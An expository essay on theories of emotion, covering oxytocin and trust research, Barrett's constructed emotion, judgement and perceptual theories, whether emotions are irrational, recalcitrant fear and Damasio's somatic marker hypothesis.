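Popular accounts often match each emotion with its own chemical, and oxytocin is known as the love hormone. It helps to start labour and release breast milk, and it promotes attachment in several mammals. Its reputation in humans comes largely from an experiment on trust that Michael Kosfeld and colleagues published in 2005. The experiment is a clear test of whether a hormone can change people's attitude to others, though trust is not quite an emotion.

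*Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes the game that Kosfeld and colleagues used. An investor decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Investors who had inhaled oxytocin through the nose sent more than those who had inhaled a placebo, and 45% of the oxytocin group sent everything they had, compared with 21% of the placebo group. Oxytocin did not make people take more risks when no other person was involved, so the researchers concluded that it specifically increased trust.

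Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* cites a 2015 review that counted six failed attempts. The original experiment's senior author then joined Carolyn Declerck and others in a large replication, whose plan they registered in advance. In 2020 they reported that their results did not support the general claim that the hormone makes people more trusting.

Another test of trust measured how securely people sealed an envelope containing confidential information about themselves. One team had reported that oxytocin had a very large effect on how securely people sealed it. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) twice failed to replicate this result. They could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

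Some of the other early findings were modest. In one experiment, 30 people matched photographs of eyes to words for emotions and got about 27 out of 36 right after oxytocin and 26 after a placebo. A later meta-analysis found that oxytocin had no effect on this test. *How factors of the therapeutic alliance interact with oxytocin neurotransmission in psychotherapy* (2025) describes the evidence on trust as mixed, with some results that seem to depend on the person and the setting. One team, for example, found that oxytocin stopped people from becoming less trusting after a betrayal.

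Antidepressants are a different case because patients take them for weeks to change how they tend to feel, not to set off a single episode of emotion.

### Barrett's theory of constructed emotion

The best-known theory of this kind today is Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. In *Reconstructing the Past*, Gendron and Barrett (2009) place it in the same tradition as Schachter and Singer's theory, and they call that tradition psychological construction. Psychologists in this tradition think the brain makes emotions out of ingredients it also uses for other mental states, such as thoughts and memories. Gendron and Barrett insist that emotions are real, but they deny that biology separates one category of emotion from another.

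According to Barrett, the brain keeps the body supplied with things like energy and water by constantly predicting what it will need and checking these predictions against signals from organs such as the heart and lungs. People experience the result as *core affect*, a feeling that is more or less pleasant and more or less agitated. Core affect becomes an emotion when the brain categorises it with a concept such as fear or anger. People learn these concepts from their own past and from others, and *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) emphasises that they vary between cultures.

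In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), Barrett describes going for coffee as a student with a man who did not much interest her. She felt flushed, her stomach fluttered, and she decided that she must be attracted to him after all. She was actually coming down with flu. Barrett considers the attraction a real emotion, which her brain had made from the symptoms of an illness.

In Schachter and Singer's theory, a person is aroused first and then looks for an explanation. In Barrett's theory, concepts are involved from the start because they shape what the brain expects to feel, and the person need not be aware of using them. Under both theories, a hormone alone is not fear. Both are still compatible with the claim that emotions are physical, since applying a concept is also a physical process in the brain.

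*A two-tier model of abduction* (2025) compares this process to reasoning towards the best explanation. On this model, people do not control how core affect registers a disturbance in the body, but they infer the feeling's most plausible cause when they categorise it. If this is right, part of having an emotion can go well or badly, as an inference can, and Barrett's inference over coffee went badly.

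Rolls argues that Barrett relies too heavily on signals from the body, given the evidence against the James–Lange theory. He also thinks she neglects rewards and punishments. On his own theory, an emotion is the state that a reward or punishment produces, and it gives an animal a goal to act on. The mouse results partly support both views. The state of the heart changed the mice's behaviour, as Barrett would expect, but only when they risked a punishment.

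Other critics believe that humans evolved a small set of basic emotions, each with its own typical expression. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* (2025) notes that a face strongly affects which emotion people see, but that the surrounding scene matters too, and that newer versions of basic emotion theory allow for this. These findings are about how people recognise emotions in others, so they are only indirect evidence about how an emotion arises.

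Babies and animals are another difficulty. If fear requires the concept of fear, it seems a mouse cannot be afraid. Barrett accepts that animals have core affect but doubts they have emotions like human fear. Many researchers who study frightened animals find this hard to believe.

Psychological construction also faces a problem about what emotions are *about*. Gendron and Barrett say that its theorists emphasise how people make sense of their inner states, while appraisal theorists, who explain emotions by a person's evaluation of events, emphasise how people make sense of their situation. Appraisal theory seems to fit anger over a stolen car better, because the owner is thinking about the theft, not trying to work out why his heart is beating fast. Barrett can answer that the concept of anger covers his situation as well as his body, so his brain categorises the theft as a wrong. But then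 much of what makes his state anger, rather than fear or excitement, is how he sees the theft.

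## Is an emotion a judgement or a perception of value?

In the 1950s and 1960s a few philosophers began to argue that an emotion must be an evaluation, or at least contain one. On this view, a man's anger at the theft of his car is, or includes, his evaluation of the theft. Emotion was a neglected subject at the time. In his introduction to the collection *Thinking about Feeling*, Solomon recalls a theory of ethics from around the Second World War that dismissed moral claims as mere expressions of emotion, with no more content than "Boo!" He credits Errol Bedford, George Pitcher and Anthony Kenny with getting philosophers to notice emotions again.

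### The argument from intentionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument that emotions involve evaluation as follows. Emotions can be fitting, like the hiker's fear of the bear, or unfitting, like her fear of the tree stump. The sensation of warmth in a bath can be neither, because feeling warm does not involve taking anything to be true. So an emotion cannot be only a sensation, and must be or involve an evaluation of its object.

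Kenny went further and held that a frightened person must *believe* that something threatens her. His examples make this look obvious. People do not fear a dangerous man if they have no idea that he is dangerous, and they will fear a harmless snake if they believe it is dangerous.

Deigh (1994), in *Cognitivism in the Theory of Emotions*, replied that a baby can stare only at something visible but need not believe that the thing is visible, and that a dog can relish only a bone that pleases it but need not have any opinion about the bone. Fear might likewise require that its object strike the person as dangerous without requiring her to believe anything. Deigh noted that in each of Kenny's examples the object differs from what the person takes it to be, a mismatch usually explained by belief. The argument from intentionality is therefore a good reason to deny that an emotion is a bare sensation,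 but it does not settle whether the evaluation is a judgement, a perception or something else.

### Solomon's stolen car

Solomon argued that an emotion is a judgement, using the example of a man who is angry at John for stealing his car. If the man learns that John only bought a car that looks like his, Solomon said, he immediately stops being angry at John, but his face stays flushed for a while. Since the same flush remains after the anger has ended, the flush was not the anger, which must have been something that ended when the man changed his mind. Solomon concluded that the anger was the man's judgement that John had wronged him. He added that if emotions were feelings, it would be "a peculiar coincidence" that they follow people's opinions so closely.

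The judgement is about John, so it differs from a judgement about the anger itself, such as that it is foolish or does the man good. The man may even believe that, all things considered, John was justified in taking the car. Solomon gave similar accounts of other emotions, holding that people cannot be embarrassed unless they find their situation awkward, or sad unless they think they have lost something. He allowed that emotions typically involve feelings, but thought a man could be angry for five years without feeling angry the whole time. In *Not Passion's Slave*, a review of Solomon's collected essays, Matthew Ratcliffe picks out his strongest statement of this point, that feelings no more make up an emotion "than an army of fleas constitutes a homeless dog."

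The example shows that the man's anger at John depends on his belief that John wronged him. It is weaker evidence that the anger is nothing more than this belief. Anger could instead consist of the belief together with the flush, the tension and the urge to confront John, in which case it would still end when the belief did. Leftover arousal can also have more effect than the example suggests. The exercise experiment of 1975 showed that it can intensify a later emotion, so a man who is still flushed from one quarrel may start another more easily.

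Experiments have not settled whether Solomon or James is right. Deigh points out that Schachter and Singer's results fit James's theory as well as they fit theories like Solomon's. The insulting questionnaire may have caused bodily changes beyond those from the adrenaline, and James could identify the men's anger with their feeling of those changes.

Solomon rejected the physical claim, but his argument does not require him to. It separates the man's anger from his flush but not from every other bodily process, and some process in the man's brain could stop as abruptly as his anger does when he learns the truth about John.

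### Nussbaum on grief

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the theory through the story of her own grief in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*. She was lecturing in Dublin when she heard that her mother, in hospital recovering from an operation, had a massive infection. She flew home the next day. When she reached Philadelphia and called the hospital, a nurse told her that her mother had died twenty minutes before.

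Nussbaum admits that her emotions felt like currents sweeping over her without her consent. Unlike currents, they were about something and depended on what she believed. Her fear and grief were about her mother. On the plane she was angry at the flight attendants for smiling as if everything were normal, and the anger went away when she reflected that they had not meant to offend her. Her grief also concerned something that mattered to her own life, since she grieved for her own mother and not for other people's mothers who had died that day.

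Nussbaum takes her account of judgement from the Stoics, who thought that judging has two stages. Something appears to a person to be so, and the person then accepts the appearance, rejects it or leaves the matter open. For example, the sun looks about a foot wide. A child may accept that, while an adult who knows some astronomy rejects it. Throughout the flight, Nussbaum had the thought of her mother's death in mind and could neither accept nor reject it. At the bedside she accepted it, and in her view accepting it was her grief, rather than a calm recognition that came before the grief.

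The judgement Nussbaum accepted has to include the value of what she had lost, since a stranger could accept that Betty Craven was dead without being upset. Nussbaum thinks nobody can fully accept the death of someone they love deeply, who is central to their life, and stay calm. She says anyone who claims to have done so is in denial.

This is convincing about the first hour, but the appeal to denial makes the theory hard to test, because any calm mourner counts as not having really accepted the loss. Grief also tends to fade faster than the judgement does. Ten years later a daughter may still think she lost someone irreplaceable but no longer be grieving. Nussbaum could reply that the mother's place in the daughter's life has changed, so the judgement has changed too, though the daughter might not agree.

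James imagined rage without its bodily feelings and found no rage left. Nussbaum reverses the thought experiment, arguing that if her pulse had never gone above sixty that day, nobody would have had any reason to conclude that she was not grieving. Both arguments rest on the reader's intuitions. The spinal-injury studies partly support her, since the patients still had emotions, but Hohmann's patients reported weaker fear and anger, which suggests that bodily feeling contributes something.

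In a note, Nussbaum nevertheless says that emotions, like other mental processes, are bodily, but that this is no reason to reduce the thoughts in them to bodily movements that are about nothing. Her theory is therefore compatible with the claim that grief is a physical process, provided that the process includes whatever happens in the brain when someone recognises a loss. It is incompatible with the claim that grief is just tears and a tight chest.

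### Objections to judgementalism

Suppose a woman concludes from old bank statements that a former partner cheated her of fifty pounds in 2009. She judges that he wronged her, but she may feel little and have no wish to act. Judgementalism seems to imply that she is angry. Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* objects that such a judgement might cause an episode of anger but could hardly be one, since there is something it is like to be angry. Nussbaum can answer that fifty pounds is too trivial, because she means judgements about things of great importance to a person's life. She also denies that thinking has to be cool and still, and says that in her own case the recognition was itself the upheaval. Solomon later suggested that these judgements contain a desire, as fear contains a desire to flee.

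Babies and animals are harder for the judgement view to explain, because they seem to be afraid without being able to accept or reject propositions. Nussbaum allows that an animal can have an emotion by seeing something in a certain way, without making a judgement it could put into words. Solomon held that animals do make judgements, such as whether something is "worth eating, worth chasing, or worth courting."

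The theory also has trouble with recalcitrant emotions, such as a person's fear of a garter snake that she knows is harmless. Nussbaum thinks that a person can hold contradictory judgements, but the philosopher Bennett Helm replies that this attributes the wrong kind of irrationality to the frightened person. Deigh suggests that she may have the thought that the snake is dangerous without accepting it, or may have no such thought. Perhaps a snake's shape and movements frighten people innately. A child who is afraid of a large dog may learn that fear is supposed to go with danger only when her parents tell her the dog won't hurt her. If so, her earliest fears involved no evaluation. A judgementalist would ask what made them fear rather than disgust or horror.

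Most of these replies widen the meaning of "judgement." By 2001 Solomon had conceded that his original theory gave the body no clear role, and he proposed counting bodily know-how as a kind of judgement, called "judgments of the body." Ratcliffe objects that if gauging the height of the stairs while running up them is a judgement, the dilation of a person's pupils at dusk might be one too, and a sudden pain in the leg at the foot of the stairs could count as the judgement that one can't climb them. The bodily reactions that Solomon had set out to exclude from emotion would then also count as judgements, and he would no longer disagree with James. Ratcliffe adds that Solomon did not hold animals responsible for their emotions, so even if every emotion is a judgement, people are not necessarily responsible for their emotions.

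Some philosophers made the theory more complex to keep its central idea. William Lyons, for example, argued in 1980 that an emotion combines a judgement with desires and feelings. Others still held that emotions involve an evaluation, but stopped calling it a judgement.

### Emotions as perceptions of value

Robert Roberts calls emotions "concern-based construals." A construal is a way something strikes a person, whether or not she believes it is that way. When a father is afraid that a house fire will hurt his daughter, the fire strikes him as dangerous because he cares about her. Someone who cared about nobody in the house might notice only how large the fire was.

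Christine Tappolet compares emotions more closely with the senses. On her theory, fear is an experience of danger, much as seeing a clear sky is an experience of blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the similarities she relies on. Emotions and sense experiences both have a distinctive feel, arise automatically and can misrepresent the world. Both also give a person some reason to believe something, although the person may later find a better reason not to. Babies and animals can see without having concepts, so on this theory they can also be afraid without them. A glass platform over the Grand Canyon may still look dangerous to a visitor who knows it is safe, just as a pencil in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

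The perceptual theory is almost the opposite of the claim that emotions are irrational. Hichem Naar (2023) explains in *Emotions and the Action Analogy* that many of the theory's defenders think people have access to value mainly through emotion, as they have access to colour mainly through sight. On this view, a creature without emotions would be unaware of much of the value in the world.

Critics of the perceptual view reply that people have reasons for their emotions but not for what they see. A man asked why he sees a wall as blue can give only a cause. Naar says that colours do not count in favour of visual experiences, whereas many philosophers think that an insult does count in favour of anger.

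Scarantino raises a different objection in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*. A lion tamer perceives the lion as dangerous but has no urge to get away from it, so fear must involve more than perceiving danger. Tappolet could answer that the tamer knows the lion is dangerous without perceiving it as dangerous, as a colour-blind person may know that a tomato is red. But the tamer surely notices the danger in the lion's movements, and probably better than his audience does.

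Prinz thought that people perceive danger by perceiving changes in their own bodies. Most of these theorists think instead that a frightened person perceives the danger directly, and they can treat her pounding heart as an accompaniment. Their theory is compatible with the physical claim, because seeing is a physical process too, and the chemistry of the retina doesn't stop people from seeing what is in front of them. However, people have eyes for colour but no separate sense organ for danger or insults.

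### Emotions as attitudes of the body

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni think that perceptual theories wrongly place danger in what fear is about, when it belongs to the attitude of fear. They distinguish what a mental state is about from the attitude a person takes to it. Believing that a train is late and hoping that it is late, for example, are different attitudes to the same thing. Scarantino gives the example of a father whose daughter is at daycare. If he has heard about a shooting at a daycare centre, he may fear that she is there. If he and his ex-wife had agreed to send her to a singing lesson instead, he may be angry that she is there. His fear and his anger are different attitudes to the same fact.

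According to Mitchell's *The Bodily-Attitudinal Theory of Emotion*, the other half of Deonna and Teroni's theory is that emotions depend on other mental states for what they are about. The father must first believe, see or imagine that his daughter is at daycare. His emotion is the stance he then takes, and Deonna and Teroni think he takes it with his body. To be afraid of a dog is to feel one's body getting ready to avoid it, and to be angry at someone is to feel one's body getting ready to retaliate. In sadness, people feel as though something were holding their body back from what they have lost.

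Of the successors to judgementalism, Deonna and Teroni's theory gives the body the largest role. Like James, they identify an emotion with a bodily feeling, but they understand the feeling as readiness to deal with something outside the body. They can therefore accept that muscles, heart and adrenaline sustain every emotion and still hold that an emotion may be appropriate or inappropriate. Fear, for example, is appropriate when there is a danger to avoid.

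Scarantino doubts that they can explain why. He compares two submersibles. One has a hull that happens to crack loudly at a certain depth, and the other has an alarm designed to sound at that depth. If both stay silent there, only the second is defective. He argues that readiness to flee can be a mistake only if the system that produces it has the function of tracking danger, and then the emotion represents danger after all. Critics also point to emotions with little bodily feeling, such as admiration for a sunset or regret over a bad hand at poker.

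### Emotions as programs for action

In Scarantino's own theory, an emotion is the mechanism that produces the readiness to act, whether or not the person feels anything. He thinks that natural selection and culture have equipped people with programs for dealing with important recurring problems. Fear deals with danger, guilt helps to repair relationships after someone has done harm, and gratitude strengthens cooperation between people who are not related. An active program makes a range of actions more likely and gives them priority over whatever the person was doing. A frightened man may run, hide or phone the police, but the emotion is the same because all of these actions serve to avoid the danger. According to Scarantino, his fear represents a situation both as dangerous and as something to get away from.

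This would help explain why Siegel and colleagues found so much variation within each emotion. Running and hiding make different demands on the heart, so fear should not produce one fixed bodily pattern. The theory also works well for animals, since researchers can study what an animal is ready to do without knowing what it feels.

Its critics doubt that every emotion has its own kind of action. Someone afraid of a rat and someone disgusted by it may both back away. A woman angry with a colleague may confront him or avoid him for a week. Scarantino can describe the goal of anger more broadly, perhaps as dealing negatively with an obstacle, but the psychologist Agnes Moors objects that such a description hardly predicts what an angry person will do. Grief makes people less ready to act in general. Hunger, however, seems to meet Scarantino's conditions, because it both indicates that people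 are short of food and directs them to eat, and it can interrupt other activities. He is willing to say that hunger and emotions work in much the same way.

On this theory, emotions can be physical processes, but the body matters because of what it does. In 1967 Herbert Simon argued that any information-processing system, including a computer, could have controls that interrupt its current task when something urgent comes up. He thought that much human emotional behaviour comes from such a system. If emotions are mechanisms of this kind, every episode of human fear can be a physiological process, but its function makes it fear, not its chemistry.

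### Emotions as responses that value calls for

Naar thinks that emotions resemble actions more than perceptions. A person can be angry against her own judgement, just as she can act against it. Emotions and actions can both be based on reasons, and the same fact is often a reason for both, as danger is a reason to be afraid and to run away. On this view, an emotion does not have to detect something's value, because the value calls for the emotion as it calls for an action.

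Solomon concluded that emotions are very like actions and that people choose them. Naar thinks they are not literally actions, because people do not become angry with a friend by intending to, and they cannot simply decide to stop being angry as they can decide to stop brushing their teeth. As a middle position, he suggests that an emotion can belong to a type of act without being an act. He compares it to a tattoo that someone got to protest against racism, which goes on communicating disapproval although it is not doing anything. He proposes that an emotion is a command that a person gives herself. Indignation, for instance, is a command to protest. The philosopher Colin Klein has described pain as a command to protect part of the body, but Naar thinks that people arrive at their emotions for reasons, unlike their pains.

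Naar offers this as a sketch, and he needs to explain the word "command" more fully, since the person does not issue the command intentionally. He suggests that another theory, which treats private resentment as a form of communication, may be too metaphorical, and the same may be true of his own. Grief is a difficult case here too, because it is not obvious what a bereaved person could be commanding herself to do.

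He leaves open how much the body contributes. *Why are Actions but not Emotions Done Intentionally* (2023) gives it a larger role, arguing that emotions and actions are both typically bodily processes that respond to reasons, and that these reasons are closely connected with what the person wants or is trying to do. It also argues that the most influential framework in the philosophy of action cannot explain why, given these similarities, people perform actions intentionally but do not have emotions intentionally. The explanation cannot be that only emotions are physical, because an action done for a reason, such as waving to a friend, also takes nerves, muscles and chemical signals.

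## Are emotions irrational?

The two halves of the slogan "emotions are irrational chemical reactions" are hard to reconcile. Digestion is a chemical reaction, but nobody calls it irrational, even in someone who can't digest milk, because that person hasn't overlooked any evidence. Digestion is arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. A state can be irrational only if reasons bear on it and it falls short of them. The American philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson raised this problem in 2003 by asking how fear, if it is an involuntary reflex, can be unreasonable in someone who knows she is safe.

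Anyone who likes the slogan must therefore either say that emotions are arational and stop criticising them as unreasonable, or keep the criticism and accept that there are reasons for and against emotions.

### Hume's case that passions are arational

The philosopher David Hume made the classic case for the first option in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He thought that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. A passion, in his view, represents nothing. It is an "original existence," a fact about the person, and anger no more refers to an object than thirst or height does. Hume concluded that no passion can conflict with reason. He even said it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

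Hume allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when someone fears something that does not exist or chooses a means that will not get him what he wants. In both cases, Hume said, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. If a car's owner is angry at John for taking it, and John never did, the owner's belief is false, but his anger is neither true nor false.

This position is consistent, but it depends on the claim that anger is not about anything, which Kenny's arguments make hard to accept. Hume himself wrote in the same book that the object of hatred is always some other person. He could explain this by saying that hatred merely causes the mind to turn to that person, but then it would be a coincidence that people reliably hate those they think have harmed them.

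In *Emotions and Motivation*, Bennett Helm objects to a wider view, which he calls Humean, that we can rationally criticise a desire only for clashing with other desires or for being a poor means to an end. He argues that this leaves out whether the thing desired is worth wanting. On his view, to fear something is to find it a danger worth avoiding, and a person can be wrong about that.

### Fitting, warranted, coherent, useful

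If reasons do bear on emotions, an emotion can fall short in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several standards with the example of a swimmer who is afraid of a shark swimming alongside her. Her fear is *fitting*, because the shark is dangerous. If the shark is instead a realistic replica that harmless marine biologists are steering by remote control, her fear is not fitting, but it is still *warranted*, because all her evidence points to a shark.

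An emotion is *coherent* when it agrees with what the person believes. If someone believes that planes often crash, his fear of flying is coherent, although it is unfitting because crashes are rare. Helm extends coherence to include agreement with the person's other emotions. If he is angry with his children for tracking mud into the house, he should also worry about cleaning it up before the guests arrive and be relieved once it is clean. If he felt neither worry nor relief, it would be doubtful that he cared about a clean house.

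Finally, an emotion can be more or less *useful* to the person's ends. A customer who has lost his receipt gets a refund by shouting at a blameless shop assistant. His anger is useful, though unfitting and unwarranted. A job candidate's anger at an insulting interviewer may be fitting and warranted but still lose him the job.

People often fail to distinguish these standards when they call something "irrational", and so do some philosophers. Haynes-Curtis, in *Emotions*, imagines a man who hears that a tiger has escaped from the zoo and then meets one in the woods. It is a stuffed tiger that his friends have put there as a joke. She calls his fear coherent but irrational, because the tiger could not hurt him. But he had heard about the escape and could see what looked like a tiger, so his reasoning was good, and "mistaken" describes him better. If his friends then show him the stuffing and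 he is still afraid, it makes more sense to call him irrational.

Haynes-Curtis also describes the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's view that all emotion is inherently irrational, for reasons that have nothing to do with chemistry. Sartre thought that emotion transforms the world into a "magical" one in which ordinary means and obstacles no longer count. For example, a person terrified by a grimacing face at the window doesn't consider that the doors are locked, the telephone is close by, and the neighbours would hear breaking glass. This describes panic well, but not all fear. A hiker who sees a bear and backs slowly away is also afraid, and she is paying close attention to means and obstacles.

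### The moralistic fallacy

D'Arms and Jacobson warned in 2000 that people often confuse whether an emotion fits its object with whether it is good to feel it. They called this mistake the *moralistic fallacy*. D'Arms gave these examples in an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*. A good friend might not be amused by a cutting joke about you, but that does not show that the joke isn't funny. Someone dressing a soldier's disfiguring wound should try not to be disgusted, for the soldier's sake, but this kindness does not make the wound any less disgusting.

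This confusion is more common with envy than with most emotions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy*, critics have called it unreasonable, irrational, imprudent, vicious and wrong to feel. Suppose a woman envies a rival who has won an award. Her envy may be ugly and may spoil her evening, but to show that it is unfitting, a critic would have to show that the award is not bad for her in the way it seems to be.

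The fallacy matters for the slogan because people often call an emotion irrational when they mean that it is unpleasant or inconvenient. Some philosophers do argue that grief is always irrational, because the mourner wants the dead person not to be dead and knows that this is impossible. But their objection is that grief contains a desire nobody can satisfy, which does not show that the mourner is wrong about her loss.

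D'Arms doubts that anyone can define danger without mentioning fear, which complicates the idea of fittingness. A person can choke on a cherry, but eating cherries is not dangerous, so a possible harm must be likely and bad enough to count as a danger. D'Arms thinks an emotionless alien could understand harms and probabilities but would not see why humans single out some combinations of them as dangerous. Two parents can agree on how often heading a football causes concussion and still disagree about whether it is dangerous for children. On his view, they disagree about whether it merits fear.

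If he is right, no measurement will settle every dispute about whether a fear is fitting. The parents can still offer each other reasons, though, and fear of a grizzly bear is clearly fitting even without a precise threshold. Pál Wallin departs further from the usual view in *Affective Engagement*, arguing that whether an emotion fits depends on the particular person's cares and commitments, not on whether it represents its object accurately. That would make it harder to criticise someone else's anger, but not impossible, since people can misunderstand what they care about.

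### Fear on a glass platform

A visitor steps onto a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon. She has read about its construction and believes it is entirely safe, but her knees shake and she grips the rail. Her fear is recalcitrant, meaning that it persists against her considered judgement, and philosophers have spent decades trying to explain what is irrational about such fear.

A judgementalist has to say that the visitor judges the platform both dangerous and safe. Grzankowski (2020), in *Navigating recalcitrant emotions*, reports wide agreement that this attributes too much irrationality to her. She is not confused about the platform and, if asked, would say without hesitation that it is safe. Nussbaum has suggested that people in this state alternate between the two judgements. Pendoley (2023), in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, defends judgementalism differently, citing experiments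 in which people keep beliefs after the evidence has turned against them. If beliefs can be stubborn too, stubbornness does not show that fear is not a belief. But people who cling to a belief usually think it is true, and the visitor does not think the platform is dangerous.

The perceptual theory has the opposite problem. If her fear is like seeing a pencil in water as bent, it is not irrational, because nobody should have to stop seeing the pencil as bent. Grzankowski thinks that something is wrong in the visitor's case, and that a consistent person would have to change either the fear or the judgement. He also describes a walker who is frightened by a brightly coloured snake, recognises it as a harmless species that mimics a venomous one, and calms down. Intuitively, she ought to calm down, but the perceptual theory does not explain why.

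Defenders of the perceptual theory can answer that people cannot train their eyes to see the pencil as straight but can often lose a fear over time, so it is reasonable to expect them to work on the fear. This answer works for a nervous flyer whose job involves travel, but not for someone who visits the canyon once in her life and has hardly neglected anything by not working on her fear.

Helm looks for a middle position. On his view, to feel fear is to feel that something deserves attention and action, which is a kind of passive assent. The visitor assents in feeling to what she denies in judgement, so her commitments conflict, though less sharply than two contradictory judgements would. Grzankowski replies that nobody has found another example of this weaker assent. Belief and assertion conflict with judgement too much, and perception and hope do not conflict with it at all.

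Michael Brady argues that the visitor's fear is irrational because it is wasteful. It primes her to escape and keeps her looking for cracks even though she believes there is no need, which is like "preparing for a race that we see no need to run." Armitage (2025), in *Preparing for the worst*, objects that a mere inclination is not irrational. A man watching a campfire may feel a brief urge to put his hand in the flames, and nobody would criticise him unless he did it. A frightened passenger who boards the plane anyway seems to deserve credit for being rational.

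Sabine Döring accepts this conclusion and holds that recalcitrant fear is irrational only if the person lets it affect what she does or how she reasons. If the visitor turns back although she thinks she should go on, she acts against her own judgement. Armitage adds an account of what goes wrong in the reasoning. Suppose the visitor starts working out which part of the rail she would grab if the glass broke. She need not believe that it will break, but she is planning as if it will, without the kind of reason that would normally justify doing so. A safety engineer making the same plan might have such a reason.

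Grzankowski's own solution is simpler. Fear is fitting only if its object is dangerous, and a judgement is correct only if it is true. So if someone fears a platform that she judges to be safe, either the platform is dangerous and her judgement is false, or it is safe and her fear is unfitting. This explains the conflict without saying what kind of state fear is. However, it also needs the claim that emotions are subject to a standard in a way that vision is not, because someone who judges a pencil to be straight when it looks bent must also be misrepresenting something.

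Döring and Armitage seem to describe the visitor best. If she walks across with shaking knees and enjoys the view, it is hard to say what she should have done differently. But Grzankowski's account explains why her two attitudes cannot both be right. It also leaves open which one is wrong, which is an advantage because sometimes the judgement is at fault. Helm imagines walking down an unfamiliar street at night, telling himself that he is perfectly safe and still feeling afraid. His fear may show that his judgement is wishful thinking. In a more famous case, which Pendoley mentions, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his feelings lead him to hide Jim instead.

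An emotion can also be irrational without being recalcitrant. Majeed (2018), in *'Irrational emotions' and their cognitive impenetrability*, describes a man who knows that people at salsa clubs routinely swap partners but is jealous when his date dances with a handsome stranger. His jealousy is arguably irrational from the start, but it is recalcitrant only if it continues despite his better judgement. Digestion could not be irrational in either way, since it does not conflict with anything a person thinks.

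### Damasio's patients and the Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people reason worse when they lose their emotions, which would be surprising if emotions only interfered with reasoning. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. Many of them scored normally on intelligence tests but had blunted emotions and managed their lives very badly. One patient, whom Damasio called Elliot, kept a high IQ after an operation on a brain tumour but lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Another spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment, then agreed to the second when Damasio suggested it.

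Damasio explained these cases with the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When a choice has turned out badly in the past, thinking about it again produces an unpleasant bodily reaction, or a trace of one in the brain, and this marks the option as bad before the person has worked through the consequences. The marker shortens the list of options to reason about, but it does not replace reasoning. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa had already suggested that emotions solve a more general problem, which is that there are always more facts than anyone can consider. The hiker's fear directs her attention to the few facts that matter for getting away from the bear.

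In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others at the University of Iowa published a test of such decisions, the Iowa Gambling Task. The player receives a $2,000 loan in play money and turns over cards from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, which the player does not know in advance.

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in every ten cards | Result of ten cards |
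|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250 over five cards | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 on one card | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $250 over five cards | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 on one card | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage went on preferring A and B.

In 1997 the team repeated the game with ten healthy people and six patients and measured how much they sweated. The healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from a bad deck, and they began to avoid those decks before they could explain why. By about the fiftieth card they said they had a hunch. Seven of the ten eventually worked out how the decks differed, and the other three still chose well. None of the patients sweated in anticipation. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

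Later experiments weakened each step of the argument from these results to the claim that people need bodily feelings to choose well. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well almost always knew which decks were better, so their choices did not require an unconscious marker. In 2002, Ian Tomb and colleagues had changed the payoffs so that the good decks carried the larger wins and losses, and players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks. The sweating may have reflected the size of the stakes rather than a warning.

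In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered another explanation of the patients' choices. In the original game, the first cards in decks A and B are attractive and the heavy penalties come later, so a player has to abandon an early preference for those decks. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played as well as healthy people. Their poor choices in the original game may therefore come from difficulty changing their minds rather than from lacking a feeling about the decks.

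There is also little evidence that players need bodily reactions. People with high spinal cord injuries and people whose autonomic nervous system had failed performed normally on the task. Damasio can reply that the brain simulates the missing reactions, which his theory allowed for from the beginning. But that makes the theory much harder to test and gives the body a smaller role than the word "somatic" suggests.

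Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence concluded in a 2006 critical review that the hypothesis needed more evidence to remain tenable, and in 2018 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described the debate as still open. The patients' troubles outside the laboratory are undisputed, and they show that someone can do well on intelligence tests and still make very bad decisions. They are weaker evidence that lost emotion causes those decisions, because the same injury can affect other abilities.

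Helm accepts that Damasio's patients lost something critical to practical reasoning, but he thinks Damasio understates the role of emotion. A positive or negative signal can push a person towards an option without giving her a reason to take it. Even if every claim about somatic markers were true, they would show that emotions are useful, but emotions could be useful and still be arational, as digestion is.

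### How emotions distort choice

Emotions also make people choose badly, which explains much of the slogan's appeal. Fear and anger often lead people to act before considering what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who panics in a burning house, ignores the firefighter's directions and runs through the nearest door into the one part of the house with no exit. His fear and his aim of getting out are both fitting, but panic makes him choose a bad means of escape.

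Fear can do similar damage more slowly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next twelve months as a result. Some travellers may have wanted to avoid airport queues, so fear probably does not account for all of these deaths. Those who did drive out of fear wanted to be safe but chose the more dangerous way to travel.

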